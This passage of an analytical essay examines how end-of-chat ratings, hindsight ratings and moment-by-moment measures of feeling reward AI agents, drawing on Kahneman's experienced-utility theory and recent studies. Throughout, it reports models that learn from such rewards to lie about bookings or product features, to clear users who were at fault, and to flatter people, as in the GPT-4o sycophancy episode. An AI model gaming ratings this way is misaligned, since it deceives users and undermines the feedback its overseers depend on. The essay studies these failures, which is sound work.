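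The researchers deliberately made the simulated users easy to exploit, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, which is too short to test whether a chatbot would neglect the middle of a conversation. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm over the short ones.

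Later work used longer conversations. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Wang and colleagues' simulated environment, where the reward is the user's emotion score at the end of the dialogue. They varied, from none to half, the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, treating the community's verdicts as the correct answers.

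Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training made the model three to four percentage points more likely to clear people whom the community had found at fault. It could still tell the guilty from the innocent about as well as before, but it sided with everyone more readily. Asking the model to tell them when they were wrong made little difference for people at fault. The rate at which it cleared them rose by 11 points with that request and by 13 points without it.

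The model in the 2024 experiments singled out the users who could be exploited. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result only when the training conversations stated what the user wanted. When the conversations didn't state this, the model lowered its standards for everyone. That case may be more realistic, since few users say they want flattery.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the final emotion score with another model's rating, from 1 to 10, of the whole dialogue. They then compared training with half validation-seekers to training with none. Among people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, the difference in clearance was 13 points with the whole-dialogue rating and 17 with the final emotion score. The rating model had no access to what the user privately wanted, but the dialogue showed how the user reacted, which was apparently enough to pass on most of the effect. Rating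 the full transcript can therefore still reward an agent for pleasing the user.

Research on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, gives reason for caution about reading people's feelings from what they type. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about a user's behavior, such as whether they would agree or complain in their next few messages or come back within a certain number of days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only to win the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from using a mixture of 26 signals.

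Replies chosen to please also drew shorter messages from the simulated users, with fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these users were disclosing less and were no better off. An analyst who estimated moment utility from the text alone would have recorded an improvement. Zhu and colleagues eventually released a version that used the mixture, and in a live test it brought more people back.

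### Has anyone seen an agent neglect the middle?

No published experiment appears to have shown that training an agent on whole-conversation ratings makes it neglect the middle of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues used a kind of reward suited to testing this, but they measured whether the model sided with people who were at fault and did not compare the earlier and later parts of its conversations.

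Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) used ratings from real people in *What you reward is what you learn*. For 12 days, a small talking robot gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall and learned from each encounter which of three speaking speeds to use and whether to be brief or detailed. It learned under three separate rewards. It received the first if the visitor gave a satisfaction score of at least 6 out of 7 after the conversation, the second if the conversation closed with thanks or a farewell, and the third if the visitor spoke at least twice.

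The reward made a large difference. Fast, detailed speech was among the best choices for getting visitors to speak twice, succeeding in 70 of 117 encounters. It never led to a proper goodbye, though the robot tried it only eight times under that reward. Under the satisfaction reward, the robot most often chose normal speed with detailed answers. It picked one style at the start of a conversation and kept it throughout, so it could not treat the middle worse than the end.

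The training methods would allow a chatbot to neglect how the user feels in the middle of a conversation. *EIBench* points out that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, normally gives every turn the same credit for the final outcome, even a turn that upset the user. The paper tries adding a reward for each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage, which helps the model learn which turns helped. But if a developer simply added up the changes in how the user felt, the total would again be the final state minus the starting one, and the user's feelings in between would still not affect it.

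The missing experiment looks feasible because the simulator that Wang and colleagues built already updates the user's emotion score after every reply. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the final score and another on the average over the conversation, keep the length fixed, and compare the users' emotion scores in the middle. If the first copy matched or beat the second at the end but left users feeling worse earlier, that would be neglect of the middle. This result would apply only to a rating rule that the researcher had chosen. Testing whether star ratings from real customers have the same effect would require collecting those ratings and a record of how the customers felt during the chat.

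## What a rating given after the outcome measures

An agent that falsely tells a customer her trip is booked can earn a good rating only if she rates it before she finds out. Users in the simulated booking experiment rated the model that early, and it learned to lie to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, warns more broadly that judgements collected within a single session reward replies that soothe people in the moment, even when those replies leave them worse off later.

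Hindsight ratings are much better at catching false promises, but they aren't obviously better at capturing what the conversation was like.

### Outcome, memory and mood

Suppose the airline asks its customer for a second rating a week after the chat. Her hindsight rating $H$ will depend on what she now knows about the outcome ($O$), what she remembers of the chat ($M$) and how she happens to feel when the question arrives ($S$). Roughly,

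$$H = w_O O + w_M M + w_S S,$$

where each $w$ is the weight she puts on that component.

If she waits to give the rating, she will know more about the outcome but will probably remember the chat less well. The ending may influence her rating less after a delay, but the delay doesn't restore her memory of the thirty-eight annoying minutes, and she may just remember less of everything.

Her mood can affect the rating at either time. At the end of the chat, she felt relieved because of the agent's last message. A week later, she might have a cold or be on holiday, and the agent controls neither. The later mood is less of a problem for training, because unrelated moods average out over thousands of customers, while an agent can learn to produce relief in nearly all of them. The airline would lose this advantage if it put the survey in the email announcing that the refund had arrived.

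We can't tell from a change between an early and a late rating which component changed. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people rated how likely they were to recommend a goal-setting session, right afterwards and again two weeks later. The chatbot's lead over a control condition shrank from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32. Perhaps people had found that the session helped less than they expected. But they might also have forgotten some of it in those two weeks, and the pleasant feeling of having just made a plan had presumably worn off.

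### How hindsight simulation works

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect their ratings is hard to justify. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that simulates the outcomes instead, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

They split time into an interaction phase, in which a person talks to the AI, and an acting phase, in which the person makes decisions and lives with the results. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends and $z$ the person's state of mind. $EU(s, z)$ is how well things can be expected to go for the person from there, given what someone in that state of mind will do. Someone who rates the AI at this point has to guess $s$, so the rating reflects the foresight value,

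$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[EU(s, z)],$$

where $b$ is the person's own belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces that belief with the estimate $P$ of a world model, a separate model that predicts what will happen:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[EU(s, z)].$$

The agent can change $b$ by making claims, but it can't change $P$ as long as developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

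Suppose that a refund is worth 10 points to an airline's customer, and that half of all refunds fail unless the customer corrects some bank details. If the agent tells her that the money is on its way, she thinks it 90% likely to arrive, so the foresight value is 9. If the agent explains the problem, she corrects the details, which raises the real chance to 80%. She believes this figure, so the foresight value is 8. An agent rewarded at the end of the chat should therefore reassure her. But if she is reassured, she doesn't correct her details, so the hindsight value is only 5, while the hindsight value of explaining is still 8. An agent rewarded after the outcome would lose three points by inflating her expectations.

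To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots as shopping assistants. A large language model played a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of the features and prices of the three products on offer. The customer questioned the chatbot and decided which product to buy, if any. With hindsight simulation, the customer then learned whether the purchase had the feature. Finally, the customer compared two shops and said which had given more satisfactory service, and these choices became the training data.

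Liang and colleagues separately scored each purchase by what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

With ordinary training, the small model Llama-2-7b reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training raised true utility to 0.18. When the same small model also served as the world model, it predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility still reached 0.12. This supports the argument about incentives, because a world model's mistakes add error but don't reward the chatbot for lying.

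Liang and colleagues also proved that longer hindsight gives better comparisons. If a rater sees $N$ steps of the aftermath and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the estimated difference between two agents is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a step counts relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no aftermath, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof has no term for forgetting. A real customer who waits 50 days knows more about her refund and less about her chat, so simulation has an advantage here besides speed: a rater can read the whole transcript and see months of consequences in the same few minutes.

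### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to a chatbot with ordinary training and half to one with hindsight training. Each person shopped for one product and rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used that choice to measure regret.

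| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, the immediate rating had no detectable correlation with true utility, so it didn't help identify the customers whom the chatbot had served well. After users learned the truth, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other chatbot's rating hardly changed.

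The differences are large, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute them to anything but the training. But buyers weren't spending their own money, and the experiment's design produced some of the agreement between hindsight ratings and true utility, because both depend heavily on whether the product had the required feature, and the experimenters had just told buyers whether it did.

The study also nearly isolates the effect of knowing the outcome. Half the participants finished in under five minutes, so they had little time to forget anything. Participants chose their questions from a short menu and received answers that the chatbots had generated in advance, so no conversation could be much more tedious than another. The study doesn't show how people would rate a forty-minute chat a week later, or whether hindsight training would make such a chat shorter.

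### The same refund after a longer chat

Hindsight training may have little effect on the length of a chat because of how Liang and colleagues define a person's utility:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $r$ is how good step $t$ is for the person, given the state of the world $s_t$ and the person's action $a_t$. The interaction ends at $k$. The sum starts at $k$, so it leaves out whatever the person went through before then.

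Two airline customers receive the same refund on the fifth day. One had the forty-minute chat, with an experienced utility of −102 in the invented example from earlier. The other had the version with only four wasted minutes, which came to 0. If each gains 50 points afterwards from having the money, and there is no discounting, $U$ is 50 for both. If the sum started at the beginning of the chat, it would be −52 for the first customer and 50 for the second.

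The bad chat could still affect $U$ through its consequences after time $k$, such as the customer missing a train or staying irritated into the evening. But the thirty-four extra minutes of annoyance don't themselves count toward $U$.

This simplification is sensible for a shopping assistant, because a television lasts for years and the conversation takes five minutes. It makes less sense for a companion app or a tutor, where the conversation may be much of what the person came for.

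In practice, the raters also see the conversation and say which shop's service was more satisfactory, so a shop can lose the comparison because its chat was tedious, even though that doesn't lower $U$. The score therefore depends again on the rater's memory of the conversation or reading of the transcript. When two agents get the same outcome, $w_O O$ is the same for both, so the rest of the rating determines which one scores higher. If the rater gives extra weight to endings, the back-loaded agent from the earlier example again beats the steady one, 7.2 to 6. Rating after the outcome removes the reward for a false promise in the last message, but an agent can still gain by ending a bad half-hour with a charming message.

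On the project's website, Liang and colleagues say that an AI can raise its reward by manipulating an evaluator's emotions as well as their beliefs, but their argument about incentives deals with beliefs. A rater who has seen the outcome no longer needs to guess it, but may still feel warmly towards the agent.

### Judging a decision by its luck

Knowing the outcome can also make people worse judges of a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to judge medical and gambling decisions that others had made under uncertainty. The raters had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, and also learned the outcome. They gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

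In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with heart pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. In every version, the patient or his doctor chose the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated this choice 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Most thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who said it should not count rated the choice higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

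Memory can't explain this, because the participants had just read the story and had to answer questions about it correctly before rating anything. The experiment used only one story. It also doesn't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them, because no group rated the choice without learning the outcome.

Outcome bias sounds worse for training than it probably is. If an agent's advice succeeds with probability $p$, raters like these will give it an average of

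$$0.68 + 1.10\,p,$$

which goes up as the odds of success go up. A single doctor with one unlucky patient has good reason to complain. An agent that learns from a hundred thousand ratings mostly sees the luck average out, and it learns to give advice that tends to work.

The averaging fails when bad outcomes are rare but severe. Suppose the airline's agent can book a tight connection or a safe one. Nine in ten customers make the tight connection, enjoy the shorter trip and give five stars, while the tenth misses it and gives one star, for an average of 4.6. Customers with the safe connection give 4.5 on average. If making the tight connection is worth 10 points to a customer, missing it −100 and taking the safe one 8, then the tight connection is worth −1 on average. It still gets the higher average rating in hindsight, because most of its customers were lucky and the unlucky ones can't give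 fewer than one star. Raters who judged each booking by what the agent knew at the time would have marked down the lucky ones too.

### Thumbs before and after people acted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from a deployed assistant on how ratings change once people have acted. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower people, which they define as giving people false beliefs, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

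The ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below average if users had acted or made value judgements against their own values, but still above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

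Summaries from the larger sample suggest why. One describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", after the other person blocked them or a quarrel got worse. Another summary, also of about 50 cases, describes people who came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

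A thumbs-down from someone who comes back to complain about a message is in effect a hindsight rating, so the low scores fit what Liang and colleagues found with shoppers. They are weaker evidence, though, because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations instead of following the same people before and after they acted. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to press thumbs-up. The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the definition of a false belief makes a thumbs-up more likely.

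How much such ratings would affect a trained model depends on what else goes into the training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. So this reward model didn't favour such replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to reduce them either.

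### What people don't find out

Hindsight corrects a rating only for the effects that the person notices. The people who regretted their messages did so after seeing the replies. But a person who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him can treat whatever happens next as more proof. In a survey six months later, he would probably say he was grateful to the assistant that first agreed with him.

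Sharma and colleagues think their counts of harm are too low for a similar reason. They could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation, and many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to the conversation to say so. An airline that relies on customers to return and complain will also miss those who have regrets but don't come back.

Liang and colleagues report a case in which their own method failed this way. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked fine, but the customer had overpaid by $180 (a true utility of 0.81 instead of 1) and had no way to know. In this version of the training, raters learned about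 the product they had bought and not about the others, so the training did less to reward honesty about the others. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything, but that requires a complete table of the facts, which nobody has for a quarrel between partners.

A newer method depends even more on what users notice. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the hindsight. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains, the model processes the conversation again with the complaint included. The words in its answer that it now assigns a lower probability are probably the ones that caused the complaint, and training makes them rarer. This needs no survey or simulated future, and it should work well for instructions that the model plainly ignored. The airline's customer would have supplied plenty of such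 corrections by the third request for her booking number, but none about a refund that was going to fail a week later.

Even someone who knows everything that happened after an interaction doesn't know what would have happened without it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

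That is weaker evidence that the advice worked than it looks, because the chatbot had also given advice in the hobby conversations, and the gap between people who followed it and people who didn't was just as large there (0.98 points against 1.00). The groups also did not differ at that stage in general well-being, which the researchers measured with questionnaires, although right after the conversation it had been slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem. People who follow advice may be more likely to improve anyway, or to report that they have.

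Suppose a customer sees an airline refund in her account and gives the agent five stars. The airline might have paid her automatically even if she had never opened the chat. She can't tell whether the agent made a difference, however long she waits before rating, and the airline can find out only by comparing her with similar customers who didn't use the agent.

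## The case for counting experience moment by moment

The airline's customer rates her chat from memory, whether she does it as the chat closes or a week later. A company could instead try to train its agent on what she felt during the chat, so that every annoying minute counted.

*Back to Bentham?* makes the most careful argument for this standard. Kahneman and colleagues start from a few axioms about when one episode is better than another and derive a rule for valuing whole episodes. On one reading they offer, a benevolent planner would try to maximise this value for people, and an agent trained on moment utility would be trying to do the same.

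### From three axioms to a sum

Each axiom concerns a person's record of moment utility over an episode.

1. Adding time in which the person feels neither good nor bad leaves the episode's total value unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. If one stretch of experience is better than another, putting it in the other's place improves the whole episode, whatever comes before or after.

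Kahneman and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts all three, along with a technical condition about continuity, must rank episodes by

$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is moment utility and $v$ is a function that never decreases and has $v(0) = 0$.

The proof divides a fixed period into $n$ equal pieces and assumes that the person's feeling is constant within each piece. Under the third axiom, people can compare what happens in some pieces without knowing what happens in the others. A theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that the value of the whole period is a sum, $V_1(x_1) + \dots + V_n(x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the feeling in piece $i$. Under the first axiom, a pleasant piece is worth the same alone, followed by neutral time, or preceded by it. A feeling therefore counts equally in every piece, so all the $V_i$ are the same function. Dividing the period ever more finely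 turns the sum into the integral.

The function $v$ rescales the slider ratings. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives the example of a planner who judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, which makes $v(-5)$ twice $v(-3)$. The slider ratings don't contain such judgements, so somebody has to decide how much extra time offsets a given difference in intensity.

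Kahneman and colleagues give a fourth axiom that makes this step unnecessary. Under this axiom, raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better. The total is then simply the area under the curve, which is how the customer's chat came to −102. People who think a one-point improvement matters more to someone in agony than to someone in a good mood will reject the fourth axiom and keep $v$.

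Even without the fourth axiom, the theorem gives the customer's chat a value of $38\,v(-3) + 2\,v(6)$, which is positive only if a minute of her relief was more than nineteen times as good as a minute of her annoyance was bad. That seems unlikely for a refund. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction make a similar mistake, remembering short, intense pleasures and giving little weight to long stretches of milder pain.

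In *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* (2019), the economist Loren Fryxell derives a similar integral without starting from pleasure. The integral sums, over time, how intensely a person prefers what is happening.

### Does the order or the date matter?

The first axiom requires a stable zero. Mitrouchev doubts that there is one, because people adapt. Someone who becomes rich enough for caviar, for example, may stop enjoying tuna. Kahneman and colleagues would answer that the tuna now produces a different feeling, while the neutral feeling has stayed the same. That is a good answer if the person's slider readings have fallen because tuna has become less pleasant to eat. But the person might enjoy tuna as much as ever and have become stricter about what to call pleasant, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the readings alone.

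Life is short, and Kahneman later wrote that a happy person doesn't spend too much time in a neutral state. Neutral time can still count as zero if the sum covers a fixed period, such as the customer's whole day. Forty neutral minutes in a chat then add nothing to the sum, but they take the place of forty minutes that she might have enjoyed.

Separability, the third axiom, is more controversial. Mitrouchev gives the example of John, who plays football and then has a beer. John rates the game 6 because he is looking forward to the beer, and the beer 7 because it is a reward. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3 because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so the order seems to matter.

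But this shows only that the order of events changes how they feel, which Kahneman and colleagues accept. They point out that a strenuous afternoon walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Their axiom is about the feelings themselves, so if John's feelings are a 6 and a 7, the total is 13 whichever comes first. Mitrouchev proposes applying the axiom only to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other, but this seems unnecessary if the readings already include those effects.

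A real counterexample to moment-by-moment counting would need two episodes with identical feelings in a different order, one of which is better. Some people believe that a life rising from misery to joy is better than one falling from joy to misery, even when the sums are equal. Kahneman challenged this kind of intuition in a thought experiment from 2000, which Mitrouchev discusses. A man unexpectedly wins two prizes, $500 and $10,000, then dies or loses his memory. He enjoys the smaller prize more if it comes first. But if we know only that he had two pleasures just before the end, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first.

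The thought experiment removes one ordinary reason for liking a good ending, the pleasant feeling it leaves. It gives no reason to reject the view that the order of experiences matters in itself. But that view is more plausible for a whole life than for a refund chat, where it is hard to see why annoyance should matter less because it came first.

The integral also gives a feeling the same weight regardless of when it occurs. Many economists consider it rational to discount the future. Kahneman and colleagues reply that discounting makes sense from the point of view of someone choosing now, but the total value of an episode doesn't depend on when anyone evaluates it. They add that discounting favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

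Mitrouchev suggests that people may have personal reasons to weight times differently. A man might give more weight to his evening with his cat, at +7, than to getting up for work, at −2. But he seems to be valuing the cat more, not the hour. Mitrouchev also presents an opposing argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined someone who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. Choosing the worse pain as a penance, or to become tougher, need not be irrational, but such reasons concern what the pain achieves. Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason for such a desire. Either way, a developer who discounts users' later feelings gives an agent an incentive to please them now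 in ways that make them feel worse later.

### The same pain plus more

Kahneman and colleagues' strongest argument is that the longer cold-water trial, which most students chose to repeat, is a dominated option, because it contains everything bad about the shorter one and adds more. The first two axioms, which underlie temporal monotonicity, are enough to show that the longer trial can't be better, so the argument doesn't depend on separability.

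Someone who rejects adding up moments can still accept that nobody should prefer an experience with the same pain plus some extra. If a rating used in training goes up when an agent adds another mildly annoying turn to a bad chat, the rating is a poor guide to what the customer went through, even if nobody can agree on the right formula for scoring the whole chat.

The students' choice would make sense if the longer trial did them some good later. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may dread the next one less, and may live longer for having it. Kahneman and colleagues can count these benefits too, since they consist of further moments, but the comparison then has to extend well beyond the examination. Such episodes lack what Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, calls personal independence, which means that an episode could be added to a life without changing any other part.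 Read could not think of a real example and rules out painful colonoscopies, because the memory of one Read had as a student is still frightening. *Back to Kahneman* concludes that experienced utility may be a safe standard only for entire lives.

That seems too strict for many everyday comparisons. Two chats that end with the same refund may affect the customer's evening slightly differently, but if one wasted thirty-four more minutes, those effects probably make that chat look worse.

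### Pain that nobody remembers

Suppose a patient can choose between two operations. In the first, she feels nothing. In the second, she is in agony throughout, and a drug then erases every trace of it. She wakes up in the same condition either way. If she still has a reason to choose the first, it must be how the second would feel while it lasted, because nothing else differs.

According to the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012), Kahneman reported that many people, himself included, would accept surgery without an anaesthetic if they wouldn't remember it. The blog's writer finds this callous towards the self who has the experience. The blog Conscious Entities (2013), which covers the mind, sets out the opposing argument that someone who has forgotten a pain is in the same state of mind as someone who never had it, so there is no difference to worry about.

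That argument is flawed because it compares the two patients only after the operation, when the difference between them is in what they experience during it. If pain mattered only through the state of mind it left behind, pain in the last hour of a person's life wouldn't matter either, and hardly anyone believes that. The forgotten operation is therefore good evidence that moment utility matters independently of memory. It doesn't show that nothing else matters, or that adding moments together is the right way to combine them.

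Some patients seem to be conscious under general anaesthesia but don't remember it afterwards. Only 0.1–0.2% of patients remember being aware, according to *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, a systematic review. Anaesthetists can test for consciousness while the patient is under by using a cuff to keep the muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm, then asking the patient to squeeze a hand. The review reports response rates as high as 34.8%. *General Anesthesia*, an article on what anaesthesia can teach researchers about consciousness, gives a figure of 5% just after doctors insert the breathing tube, and notes that patients rarely remember these episodes.

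A patient who squeezes a hand isn't necessarily in pain, so these rates don't measure forgotten suffering, but they show how much an interview after the operation can miss. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* similarly distinguishes deep enough anaesthesia, which prevents the experience, from an amnesia drug, which may prevent only the memory. Real cases are also more complicated than the thought experiment, because conscious episodes during surgery can raise the risk of post-traumatic stress.

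### Whether feeling is all that counts

In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues applied their theory only where someone had separately judged experience to be relevant. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) went further and defined happiness as average moment utility over a period. He took moment utility to be the strength of a person's inclination to continue or stop the present experience.

The philosopher Fred Feldman objected that people can be happy without wanting an experience to continue. Gregory (2014), in a review of Feldman's *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, describes Feldman's example of a racing driver who will be happy only if the car's position keeps changing. Zimmerman, in another review of the book, reports Feldman's point that people may also want an experience to continue out of curiosity when they aren't enjoying it. The companion apps discussed earlier support this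 point, since a hint that there was more to say kept people chatting without increasing their reported enjoyment. A company that treats minutes of use as a sign of pleasure makes the mistake Feldman describes.

Feldman's objection is about what to measure at each moment, and his own theory still combines moments. It holds that people are happy to the extent that they are more pleased than displeased about things, and that their happiness over a period is the total or average of that balance. Zimmerman largely agrees but raises a harder case, in which Joe takes pleasure in something and is equally displeased with himself for enjoying it. In Feldman's theory the two cancel out, but Zimmerman is inclined to call Joe unhappy because Joe's displeasure is a judgment about his pleasure.

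People sometimes change their minds much later about whether they were happy. *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (Alexandrova, 2005) describes someone who is elated when a rival fails and afterwards feels ashamed. Alexandrova thinks this person may decide on reflection that the elation was never happiness, a judgement that a sum of moments can't take into account. Kahneman could reply that the shame is unpleasant and so lowers the total when it arrives, but the elation would still count as happiness. Another of her examples, borrowed from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, is a woman who is content for years with a partner who secretly uses her. When she finds out, she may reasonably revise her view of how well her life was going then, even though she remembers accurately how it felt.

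These examples are persuasive arguments against treating moment utility as a complete measure of well-being. Read adds Vincent van Gogh, who might have preferred his life of struggle to a happier but unremarkable one. Economists also disagree about whether survey answers on happiness measure utility at all. In *Utility and Happiness*, Kimball and Willis (2023) take a position between ignoring those answers and treating felt happiness as roughly the same as moment-by-moment utility.

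But an incomplete measure can still suit a particular purpose. Alexandrova suggests that moment utility may be the right measure for a colonoscopy, where sparing people needless pain matters most, but not for a court, where fairness matters most. Support for disabled people falls between the two, because dignity and autonomy matter as well as feelings. By this reasoning, moment utility is a good way to judge how an airline handles a refund, provided the airline separately checks whether the money arrives. It is a much worse way to judge a companion app that someone confides in every night.

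### An agent that maximises moment utility

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with half an hour of homework. If it gives her the answers, her feelings score +2 each minute, for a total of 60. If it makes her work them out, her feelings score −1 each minute, for a total of −30, but she also avoids two hours of panic at −2 before the exam. Avoiding that panic is worth 240 points, so the second approach is worth 210. An agent rewarded for her feelings over the whole term will make her work out the answers, while one rewarded only for her feelings during the session will give them to her. The main fault is therefore adding up her feelings over too short a period.

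A similar correction removes the incentive to prolong every pleasant chat. An hour at +2 with a chatbot is a loss if the user would otherwise have spent it at +4 with friends. The reward should be

$$\int \big(u(t) - u_0(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $u_0(t)$ is how the user would have felt without the chat, and the integral runs for as long as the chat makes a difference. A company could estimate the average of $u_0$ from similar people who don't use the chatbot.

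Flattery is harder to deal with, because measuring experience over a longer period may not expose it. If a chatbot persuades a man that his poems are brilliant, he might enjoy the belief for years without showing the poems to an editor. The sum of his moment utility would be high. Anyone who thinks the chatbot has still done him a disservice needs a reason other than how he feels, as with the woman whose partner was deceitful.

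### Approval and the GPT-4o update

Companies collect immediate approval, such as a thumbs-up on a single message, but they don't yet have a continuous record of users' feelings. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows what can go wrong with using immediate approval.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

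The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, which also included better use of ChatGPT's memory of users and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because feedback can favour agreeable answers. The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't conclude that the thumbs ratings alone caused the problem.

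The tests before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. In trials with users, the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model has learned to win thumbs-ups by agreeing with people, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will make it look better.

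OpenAI's first response, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with impulsive actions people later regret, but it also makes the feedback depend on memory again.

A thumbs-up is also different from feeling good. A man who is furious with his brother might ask ChatGPT who is right, approve of a reply that takes his side, and be angrier after reading it. The rating would go up while his moment utility went down. OpenAI's mention of anger and negative emotions gives some reason to think this happens. Nobody recorded how users felt, so we can't say whether an agent trained on their feelings would have behaved better. It would have had less reason to fuel the man's anger, but perhaps just as much reason to flatter him.

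### Reading faces and bodies

Facial or bodily measures might track feelings more closely than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do. The man with two toasters in Kahneman and colleagues' example doesn't remember his shocks, but he gasps and pulls back his hand each time. A camera or sensor could record these reactions without interrupting anyone. It could also cover people who never press a rating button, and the thirty-eight minutes that the customer's five-star rating leaves out.

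These measures are far from perfect. Kahneman and colleagues note that facial, physiological and verbal signs of pleasure correlate imperfectly, and suggest relying on what the signs have in common. A single number may also be too few to describe a moment's experience, since Kahneman acknowledges that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate systems that can be active at once. Some feelings may also have no visible signs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a drug, described in AskPhilosophers (2011), that leaves patients paralysed but in pain during an operation and afterwards wipes their memory. Neither a camera during the operation nor a questionnaire after it would detect the pain.

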